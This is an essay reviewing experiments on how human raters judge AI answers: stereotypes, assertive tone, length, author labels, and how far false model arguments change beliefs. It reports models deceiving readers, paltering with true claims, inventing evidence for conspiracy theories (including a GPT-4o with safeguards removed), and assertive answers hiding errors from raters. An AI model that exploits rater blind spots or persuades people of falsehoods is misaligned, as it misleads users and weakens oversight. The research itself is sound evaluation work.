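Raters' opinions of a group are also linked to how they label text about it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021), 857 American adults rated eight social groups on traits such as intelligence and friendliness, then marked which of 56 social-media posts about those groups were hate speech. Participants gave about 3% more hate labels to posts about a group for each extra point they had given it for competence on an eight-point scale. Warmth ratings had no clear link to the labels. The researchers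 chose posts on which experts disagreed and did not treat any label as correct. The study measured what raters consider hateful, which may have little to do with what they find persuasive.

If raters consistently preferred stereotypical answers, reward models trained on their choices should learn to prefer them too. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models and found no consistent pattern. One of the tests, StereoSet, offers three continuations of a sentence. For "He is an Arab from the Middle East", one calls him a pacifist, another calls him a probable terrorist, and the third is about a dog that wants a walk. Two reward models, UltraRM and LLM-Blender, preferred the stereotypes. Three others were about equally likely to choose any of the options, including the irrelevant one, so their lack of bias may only reflect poor language comprehension.

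Even a consistent preference would be weak evidence about raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on large amounts of human writing, which includes stereotypes, and some then train it partly on other models' judgements. A stereotype in a reward model could therefore come from these sources rather than from raters. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

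### Whether models write stereotyped persuasion

Models do produce stereotyped persuasive text. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models for persuasive messages, using pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. One pair requested a message asking a sibling to learn a language with the user. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote a message to a brother that described this as "a game-changer" for their careers, and one to a sister that described it as a chance to spend quality time together. Across all 13 models, messages to women were warmer and more emotional, while messages to men were more direct and appealed more to logic.

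A language model scored these differences in tone, and human annotators who compared pairs of Llama's texts noticed them too. This does not show that women find the warm version more persuasive or that men prefer the direct one. Pauli and colleagues say that measuring which style works better was outside the scope of their study. The stereotype here is also about the reader, not the people the text describes.

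Stereotypes about a text's supposed author could also affect raters. *Authors’ academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* describes three experiments on science texts in German. The author's academic expertise affected how credible readers found the text, but the author's gender did not.

### A test that would settle the question

One test is to write a text, change only the group it names, and compare the ratings. However, changing the group can also change whether a claim is true. In many countries, "most nurses are women" is true and "most nurses are men" is false, so a rater who prefers the first is right. The texts could avoid this problem by describing invented people, with a written record of each case to establish what is true.

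For example, a model's summary of an accident might say that the driver misjudged a gap and hit a parked car. The driver is 81 in half the versions, which fits a stereotype about old people's driving, and 45 in the other half. The accident record either confirms the summary or attributes the crash to brake failure. The summary's wording is the same whether it is true or false, and the researchers know which it is because they wrote the record. They would need many such cases, covering different groups and traits. Each rater should see only one version of each case, since someone who saw more than one would guess the purpose.

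A study should score persuasiveness, plausibility and accuracy separately, preferably with different raters for each so that one answer doesn't influence another. The accuracy raters should have the record, but the plausibility raters should not, because their scores are meant to show what people assume before they check.

| Invented results | True summaries accepted | False summaries accepted | Sensitivity, d′ | Acceptance threshold, c |
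|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver is 45 | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Driver is 81, and raters lean towards the stereotype | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 |
| Driver is 81, and raters overlook errors that fit it | 70% | 45% | 0.65 | −0.20 |
| Driver is 81, and raters distrust stereotypes | 62% | 22% | 1.08 | 0.23 |

Raters who lean towards the stereotype are more likely to accept summaries that portray an older driver badly, whether or not they are true, but they can still tell true summaries from false ones as well as before. Raters who overlook errors that fit the stereotype have become worse at telling them apart, perhaps because nothing prompts them to read the record closely. If raters instead distrusted summaries that fit the stereotype, they would accept fewer false ones but also reject more true summaries about older drivers.

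The other scores would help explain these results. If the stereotypical version seemed more plausible but raters judged its accuracy just as correctly, they would have overcome their assumptions by checking the record. If it scored higher only for persuasiveness, raters might be predicting that other people would believe it. That would matter mainly when raters are asked which answer is more convincing, rather than how accurate the answers are.

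### When a stereotype carries real information

Some stereotypes reflect actual differences between groups. A rater who can't check an answer fully should then use the base rate, which is how often claims of that kind are true. For a rater who wants as many correct verdicts as possible, signal detection theory gives the best threshold as

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of outputs that are true. Suppose that 60% of the outputs that fit a stereotype are true, compared with 40% of those that contradict it, and that a rater's sensitivity is 1. The best thresholds are about −0.41 for outputs that fit and 0.41 for those that don't. With these thresholds, the rater accepts 46% of the falsehoods that fit the stereotype and only 18% of those that contradict it, yet gets 70.5% of verdicts right. Using a threshold of zero for both would get 69% right.

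A large gap between the two false positive rates therefore doesn't prove irrational bias. Researchers could test for it by including some stereotypes that match the statistics and others that don't. Raters who favored the inaccurate ones just as much would be following the stereotype rather than the base rate. Researchers could also check whether raters rely on the record. If it shows that the brakes failed, accident rates among 81-year-olds are irrelevant, and a rater who has read it should reach the same verdict at either age.

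Even sensible use of base rates by raters causes a problem when their ratings are used to compare or train models, because it rewards a model for filling gaps in its knowledge with whatever is typical of a group. Raters are less likely to notice when the model is wrong about someone untypical.

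## Experiments that vary the style of model answers and check the errors

To test whether style hides errors, researchers need answers in different styles and a reliable record of which ones are wrong, but it is hard to get both. Researchers who change a model's tone usually have to find the errors themselves afterwards. Experiments that plant errors in advance have mostly varied simpler features, such as length. The two experiments that come closest to having both date from 2023 and used that year's models. Later studies have mostly examined related influences, such as an argument attached to an answer or a label naming its author.

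### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking and colleagues asked five models, including Meta's Llama 2 and two from the company Cohere, to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if the model knew the topic very well, and another was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Two more asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for technical language, as if from an expert. The models also answered without a style instruction.

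This produced 1,500 answers, which crowdworkers rated 7,200 times, including quality checks. As before, one group scored quality and another marked errors, while a third scored assertiveness and complexity. The table shows how often the crowdworkers found a factual error, and how often the researchers found one in the 300 answers they checked. It excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

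| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

From the cautious to the assertive answers, the error rate falls by two thirds according to the crowdworkers' labels but doubles according to the researchers'. An evaluation that relied on the crowdworkers would have ranked the assertive style as the most accurate of the five, although it was one of the two least accurate by the researchers' labels. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most 9% of the wrong assertive answers, 21% of the wrong answers written without an instruction and 57% of the wrong cautious ones. If the subset was typical, their false positive rates were therefore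 at least 91%, 79% and 43%.

The crowdworkers could have done better, because they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and typically made over £13 an hour, which implies that they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. Few people could look up many facts in that time, so the raters may have relied on tone instead.

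Lack of time for searching doesn't fully explain why crowdworkers missed errors, because they also missed inconsistencies, which they could have caught using the text already on the screen. An answer is inconsistent when it misrepresents material in the request, such as the article it is meant to summarise. Crowdworkers found inconsistencies in 2.6% of assertive answers, compared with the researchers' 19.3%, and in 8.5% of cautious answers, compared with 14.6%.

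Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked, although Hosking and colleagues had also expected it to make answers seem more knowledgeable. If anything, the crowdworkers missed more errors in simple answers than in technical ones.

### How much the researchers' labels can show

The percentages in the researchers' column fit samples of about 48 to 60 answers per style. If so, the 24.6% for assertive answers represents 14 wrong answers, and the 12.5% for cautious answers six. By a rough calculation, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers was 17 percentage points (give or take 15) wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones. It was only 6 points wider for assertive answers than for answers written without a style instruction, which could easily be chance. The experiment supports a difference between assertive and cautious answers, but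 it can't show whether assertiveness makes raters less vigilant or caution makes them more so.

The researchers also had a hypothesis, and they could usually have guessed an answer's style from its tone, even without being told which instruction had produced it. They may have looked harder for errors in the assertive answers, which would exaggerate the effect, or been swayed by the tone themselves, which would hide part of it. The labels would have been more convincing if they had come from people who didn't know the hypothesis and had to cite a source for each verdict.

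The crowdworkers marked three times as many factual errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, and this part of the result doesn't depend on these labels. The labels are needed only to rule out that the cautious answers really did contain more errors, and they would have to be badly wrong to miss a difference that large.

A more serious problem is that the cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. One of Cohere's models, when told to be cautious, said it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks down that answer may be reacting more to its uselessness than to its tone.

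Assertive answers also received higher scores for overall quality. Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises quality scores or good answers seem more assertive. The wording of the rating form makes the second explanation more likely than it first appears. Raters scored how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers ought to be persuasive.

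The finding that factual errors had little weight in overall scores, from a separate set of 900 outputs, also needs some caution because it relied on crowdworkers to mark the errors. If they missed most of them, as they seem to have done in the later experiment, the analysis would underestimate how much factual errors affect the scores. The raters who scored quality may have lowered their scores for errors that the error markers missed.

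### Errors planted in advance

Researchers can avoid most disputes about which answers contain errors by planting the errors themselves. For *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji took 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. There were six kinds of answer, each written in about 100 words and again in about 50. One kind was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had several minor errors and one had several major errors. The other two kinds were factually correct but had the spelling or grammatical mistakes of someone learning English. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended faults.

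On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 377 Americans compared pairs of answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. The "experts" had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, which was reasonable since the questions were general. Wu and Aji then converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. Elo ratings follow the Bradley–Terry formula on a scale where every 400 points of difference multiply the odds by ten. All versions start at 1000, and a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

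| Version of the answer | Rating from crowdworkers | Rating from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

With crowdworkers as judges, a long answer with several major errors would be expected to score 58% against a short answer with none. With experts, the short correct answer would be expected to score 69%. Wu and Aji conclude that judges in general forgive factual errors more readily than brevity or bad grammar. This is true of the crowdworkers but not of the experts, who rated ungrammatical answers well above answers with several errors, even minor ones.

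The crowdworkers probably didn't believe all of these falsehoods. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, for stress. An attentive reader would have noticed something wrong, so an obvious explanation is that many raters clicked through without reading.

But carelessness alone should have weakened all of the crowdworkers' preferences about equally. Averaged over the six kinds of answer, halving the length lowered scores by 93 points with crowdworkers and 154 with experts. Major errors lowered scores by an average of 50 points with crowdworkers and 234 with experts. The crowdworkers' penalty for brevity was therefore 60% as large as the experts', but their penalty for major errors was only 21% as large. They seem to have looked at the answers closely enough to see which was longer, but not to notice what was false.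 The experts took about two minutes over each comparison, while the crowdworkers could submit a choice after 20 seconds.

Length didn't seem to hide the errors either, since major errors lowered ratings more in long answers than in short ones for both groups. Longer answers were rated higher whether or not they were true. The experts' ratings are too imprecise to say much more, because some versions appeared in only 28 comparisons.

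*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) reports another experiment with a similar purpose. *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that misinformation and cues of authority can sway both human raters and model judges.

### Arguments for the wrong answer

A chatbot can also defend a false answer with reasons. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings to see how much such reasons change a rater's judgement. They took 100 questions from two tests of common sense, each with its official right answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o, which had produced the most believable arguments in a small trial, wrote one argument for and one against each answer. Raters saw an answer with one or both arguments and rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

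One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The official answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o argued against it by pointing out that people in many households share a bedroom and that the bedroom might not have a radio. Neither point is evidence about the person in the question, but both bring to mind circumstances in which the answer would be wrong.

Averaged over the two tests, without an argument, right answers scored 4.2 and wrong answers 2.4. An argument in favour raised the score of wrong answers to 2.8, and an argument against lowered the score of right answers to 3.0. A model that defended the wrong answer and attacked the right one could therefore make the two seem almost equally plausible. On the test of social situations, the wrong answers would have scored slightly higher than the right ones, at 2.81 to 2.72.

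Right answers scored lower when accompanied by arguments in their favour, at 3.9 rather than 4.2. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is obvious after all. But the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the new raters may have been less willing to use the ends of the scale. That would lower the scores of right answers and raise those of wrong answers even if the arguments had no effect.

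Comparing only the new ratings avoids this problem. Right answers scored 3.9 with an argument in favour and 3.0 with one against, while wrong answers scored 2.8 and 1.9. The side GPT-4o argued changed the ratings by about 0.9 points for both right and wrong answers. As with repetition, this looks more like a change in the acceptance threshold than in sensitivity.

These are judgements of plausibility, and a wrong answer could still be possible. A rater may have been right to change his mind when the model mentioned a relevant circumstance he hadn't considered. The arguments also added content, so their effect isn't due only to style. Other researchers have measured how much deliberately deceptive models change people's beliefs.

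### The name on the text

Nahar and colleagues changed only what they told readers about who wrote the text. They recruited 505 people in the United States and gave each one 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that Nepalis should keep their traditional fear of snakes because it has saved many lives. Four groups each saw a different label, which attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human assisted by an AI, or an AI assisted by a human. A fifth group saw no label. In fact, humans had written all of the comments with help from AI.

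Participants rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5. Comments without fallacies averaged about 3.8, with little difference between labels. Fallacious comments averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 when the label named an AI, but 3.35 when it named a human and 3.37 when it named a human with AI assistance. Naming a human raised the scores of only the fallacious comments, so it reduced people's sensitivity, which GPT-4o's arguments in the previous experiment did not do. People who thought they were reading a human's work also finished in about 25 minutes rather than 28, which suggests that they read less critically.

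A difference of nearly a full point is surprisingly large for a label, and a replication would be useful. The gold labels are also debatable, because experts often disagree about whether these comments contain fallacies. The result is mildly reassuring for ordinary rating work, where raters usually know that a chatbot wrote the answers. Participants who were told this were nearly as strict as those who saw no label. The risk is greater when raters compare a model's text with a person's and think they can tell which is which.

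### What people reward in conversation

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people talked to chatbots in late 2023 about their values, a controversial issue or a subject of their choice. Participants first said how much they cared about seven qualities in an answer. Then up to four models answered their opening message, and they rated each answer from 1 to 100. In all, they rated 29,347 answers from 21 models.

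Before they began, participants rated the importance of "factual and informative responses" at 89 out of 100 on average, almost the same as helpfulness, which they rated highest. They were not asked about length, but of the features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest link with ratings. Among answers to the same message, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other measured features and for which model wrote the answer. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusal language with ratings 2.1 points lower. In later turns, participants chose between two answers from the same model and still tended to prefer the longer one.

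People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but this perception had almost no link with the density of numbers and names in an answer. The question combined "factual" and "informative", and a longer answer often is more informative, so the result does not show that people mistake length for truth. Chen and colleagues did not independently check the facts, so the longer answers may have been more accurate, less accurate or neither.

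People who said they cared more about a quality did not give detectably more weight to the text features meant to represent it, though they did give higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as having it. Specific requests predicted these weights better. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave less weight to length. A rater may sincerely put accuracy first and still judge it by features such as length.

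*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a small qualitative study, suggests how this happens. Three raters, all researchers on the project team, evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat over three rounds. They tended to give credit for long answers and many references without consistently checking whether the references were relevant or existed. They also confused the criteria, for example by rating an answer lower on correctness because it lacked depth.

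In the third round, some questions were about things that didn't exist. When asked what had changed in a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three raters objected. They were academics who knew the purpose of the study, so knowing about the problem wasn't enough to prevent it. But Oliveira and colleagues didn't show other raters the same answers with fewer words or references, and three raters are too few to establish how common these habits are.

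### Text that feels easy to read

Processing fluency may give polished prose an advantage that doesn't come from length or tone. *Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read, liked better* reports four experiments comparing persuasive messages by GPT-4o with messages by ordinary people. The human messages were easier to read by objective measures, but readers found GPT-4o's messages easier in the first two experiments, and also judged them more truthful and liked them more.

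The third experiment matched the two sets of messages for objective reading ease, and the fourth also matched their arguments. GPT-4o's advantage remained both times. Better arguments alone are therefore unlikely to explain it, and the results show that a text's measured reading ease can be a poor guide to how easy it feels to read. The researchers suggest that readers constantly predict what will come next, and that text from a model is easy to predict because models generate it in much the same way.

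If this is right, ordinary readability scores may not detect the kind of fluency that sways raters. But the experiments measured how truthful messages seemed, not how often readers accepted false ones. A model's prose could make both its accurate and inaccurate messages seem more truthful, much as GPT-4o's arguments about common sense did for right and wrong answers.

### When style is a reasonable guide

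The most consistent finding across these studies is that crowdworkers preferred longer answers. This held in Wu and Aji's comparisons, in the PRISM conversations and in Hosking and colleagues' data, where quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. But only Wu and Aji knew which of the longer answers were wrong. They note that their criteria included level of detail, so raters who chose the longer answer may partly have been following instructions.

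The findings are less consistent on whether style makes errors harder to spot or makes everything seem better. The human label affected only bad arguments, while GPT-4o's arguments affected both right and wrong answers. It is unclear which effect assertiveness has, because Hosking and colleagues report overall error rates but not how often crowdworkers wrongly marked errors in accurate answers.

The cleanest test would rewrite one false answer in two tones without changing its claims, and do the same with a true answer. None of the experiments did this, so some of the raters' apparent gullibility may be reasonable guessing.

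Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that it sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A confident answer then has a 79% chance of being right, and a hesitant one only 48%. A rater with no time to check should trust the confident answers more, even though this means accepting some confident mistakes. But if the developer instructs the model to always sound confident, a confident answer has only a 70% chance of being right, and a rater who still assumes 79% will overestimate the model's accuracy.

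In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, hidden instructions determined the tone of the answers, so tone revealed little about what the model knew. The crowdworkers had no way of finding this out. Trusting assertive answers misled them here, but it may be a sound habit elsewhere. Nahar and colleagues make a similar point about labels, which were uninformative in their experiment but are sometimes informative elsewhere.

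This defence may excuse a rater who can't check an obscure date and trusts a confidently worded answer. It doesn't excuse a rater who fails to notice that a summary misrepresents an article on the same screen, or who prefers a long answer that recommends ten cups of coffee a day for stress, because those raters had better evidence than style and didn't use it.

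## Experiments that measure whether false model text changes beliefs

The ratings in the previous experiments need not match what people believed. Other researchers have tested directly whether text from a model changes beliefs.

These experiments leave little doubt that false text from a model can change beliefs. Whether it changes them more than true text does is less clear, because people who are already mostly right can move further towards error than towards the truth.

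### How far false text moves readers

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI explanations affect belief in news headlines. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave a verdict on each headline, sometimes the wrong one, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdicts. Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, prompted to complete a phrase such as "This is true because". The researchers favoured explanations that stayed close to the headline and repeated few words, so participants saw GPT-3's most coherent output. The table gives the average ratings implied by the study's regression.

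| Verdict from the AI system | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no explanation | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Correct, with explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong, no explanation | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong, with explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

When an AI system gave a wrong verdict on a headline and explained it, participants rated false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. Most of this effect came from the verdict alone. Adding the explanation moved ratings only another 0.25 points in the wrong direction, for both true and false headlines. In a separate group that judged trivia, explanations had no reliable effect beyond the verdict's. Much of the effect may therefore come from deference to an AI system that seems to know the answer.

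In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a financial incentive to answer quiz questions correctly. The quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some people took it alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model from 2024) or another participant who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. They were not allowed to search the web.

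People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when a paid person argued for the wrong answer, and to 55.1% when Claude did.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests of falsehood, three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for or against the theory in a conversation where the participant could send up to ten messages.

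In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. When it generated arguments for the theory, participants' belief rose by an average of 13.7 points. One participant started out 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o's replies cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings, and the participant ended up 99% sure. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, belief rose by an average of 11.9 points, so OpenAI's safeguards made no reliable difference.

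Some newer models might refuse such a request. Kowal, Timm and colleagues found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request in their test.

### Whether true text moves readers as far

In theory, either true or false text could be more persuasive. True conclusions usually have better evidence behind them, but a model can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing for a false one.

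Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, based on how far participants revised their ratings in either direction. Deceptive explanations changed ratings of true headlines by 0.40 points more than honest ones did, and ratings of false headlines by 0.29 points more. (An appendix table labels these figures "trivia" and "headlines" rather than true and false headlines.) The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and it is biased towards deception. If someone gives a true headline a 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, but a deceptive one can lower it by three. Honest explanations would therefore produce smaller changes even if they were equally convincing.

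The other two experiments allow a fairer comparison. The table shows how many points each persuader moved people in the direction it argued for. The quiz figures are changes in the percentage of correct answers, compared with people who took the quiz alone. The conspiracy figures are changes in belief on the 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Arguing for the truth | Arguing for a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
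| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Paid people, quiz | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3, second quiz | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o without safeguards, conspiracy theories | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Standard GPT-4o, conspiracy theories | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims, conspiracy theories | 11.2 | 4.8 |

Claude seems to have been slightly better at arguing for wrong answers than for right ones, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Quiz takers also had more room to move toward wrong answers, since they got 70% right without help. The z conversion from signal detection theory adjusts for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. On the z scale, Claude moved people by about 0.40 in both directions.

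In a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 moved people by about 0.29 towards right answers and 0.49 towards wrong ones. The follow-up replaced questions about the future with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, so this result may be due to the new questions, the model, or both.

Costello and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing unsure participants. Their beliefs started at about 55, near the middle of the scale, so they had similar room to move either way. In the first two experiments, GPT-4o's arguments for and against conspiracy theories did not differ reliably in strength. Its arguments for right and wrong answers to common-sense questions had also moved plausibility ratings by about the same amount.

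This symmetry is less certain than it looks, because everyone in these experiments heard an argument, so there was no comparison group to show how ratings change without one. If ratings tend to rise by two points when people answer a second time, the real effects in the first experiment were 11.7 points for the theories and 14.1 against. The averages also hide that GPT-4o was better at getting people to abandon a conspiracy theory. Its arguments against the theories moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while its arguments for them moved only 8% that far, though they made many people slightly more inclined to believe.

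Conspiracy theories are also an imperfect stand-in for falsehoods, since some turn out to be true. Still, neither experiment suggests that true claims reliably sound more convincing than false ones when there are no restrictions on how a model argues.

### Whether false claims do the persuading

A model can argue for a false conclusion with claims that are mostly true. To find out how much false claims mattered, Costello and colleagues ran a third experiment in which they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate model with web access rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The standard GPT-4o's claims had averaged 77 when it argued for conspiracy theories and 89 when it argued against them. Under the new instruction, both averages were about 90.

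Arguments against the theories lowered belief by 11.2 points, about as much as before, but arguments in favour raised it by only 4.8. The effect of arguments in favour shrank partly because GPT-4o failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was meant to. In these conversations, it often began by supporting the theory but then brought up facts that contradicted it, and participants ended up believing the theory less. Even when GPT-4o did promote the theory, the effect was 67% smaller than in the second experiment. The researchers recruited separately for each experiment, but the two groups responded similarly to arguments against the theories, so a difference between the groups probably doesn't explain such a large fall.

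However, GPT-4o could mislead people without making many false claims. In the standard experiment, even the most accurate quarter of conversations in which it argued for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 9.7 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model might mention a real government secret and leave out everything that shows it is irrelevant. A rater who checks such an answer claim by claim could find no errors.

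The number of claims may matter more than whether they are true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with a control group's. They used eight prompts that recommended different ways of persuading. A prompt to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also moved opinions more than prompts that recommended storytelling or moral appeals (UK AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends Report*).

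Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, those that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more. The average correlation was 0.76, but eight prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and the plausible range is 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

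Those extra claims were often wrong. With the prompt for facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that persuaded people most, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions. A rater would have to check more than 20 claims to find them all.

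Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the errors are a by-product of making many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. To test this, they told one of Meta's Llama models to use fabricated information. Persuasion did not rise and, if anything, fell by 0.7 points. But the instruction made only an extra 2.5% of claims inaccurate, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. After controlling for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion, which is somewhat better evidence for their view.

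The topics probably explain why this result differs from the conspiracy experiments, where limiting GPT-4o to the truth made it much less persuasive. A model can find many true points on either side of a question about public transport or taxes, so it gains little by adding false ones. It can find far fewer true points to support the claim that the moon landings were faked.

In 2024, Anthropic had its models write persuasive arguments using four prompts, one of which let the model make up facts, statistics and sources. The study had 3,832 participants and covered 28 topics, according to Axios' *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024). Anthropic averaged each model's persuasiveness over the four prompts, so the scores do not show how much the freedom to invent contributed. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its newest model was Claude 3.

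Confident wording may also make messages more persuasive. Claude's messages in the quiz contained more words such as "completely" and "totally" than people's messages, and persuaders who used more of these words were more successful. Of the five language features that Liu and colleagues compared, only this one reliably accounted for part of Claude's advantage. Hedging words such as "maybe" and "probably" had no clear link with success. But nobody varied the wording while keeping the argument the same, and DeepSeek used the emphatic words even more than Claude without being more persuasive overall.

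Danry and colleagues found that explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the headline did not follow from the explanation. Poor logic made no reliable difference for true headlines that the system called false. People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated their knowledge. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking did not resist deceptive explanations reliably better than others.

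### Experience and correction

People can learn to distrust a model that misleads them. On the first quiz question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a paid person's. This advantage shrank by about one point per question, while the paid people's influence stayed about the same. Compliance with Claude's advice fell by 1.58 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but showed no statistically reliable decline when it argued for right ones. The drop for wrong answers was about 14 points between the first question and the last.

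This pattern suggests that quiz takers became more discerning as well as more suspicious, because someone who just began to ignore Claude would have followed less of its good advice too. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. After a quiz taker had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

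Raters may get less of this practice than the participants did. Claude argued for the wrong answer on about half of the questions, and some of those were easy enough for people to notice the error. A model that makes one mistake in 20 answers, on subjects the rater doesn't know well, gives the rater few chances to learn that its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

Explicit correction worked better. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it might have misled them, then used a second conversation to correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its original level, so the false belief had not become entrenched, at least within a single session. But participants may also have felt that the researchers now expected them to reject the theory. Ordinary readers also don't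 receive a list of the false claims they have just read.

Without correction, some of the effect of a persuasive conversation lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change in their political opinions remained.

### Labels that name an AI as the author

A simpler warning is to tell readers that a model wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They gave each of 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message and others that a human policy expert had. A third group saw no label.

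Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made no significant difference to this change, to how accurate readers thought the message was, or to whether they would share it. Compared with no label, its estimated effect on support was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the message's effect. About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, so few overlooked it.

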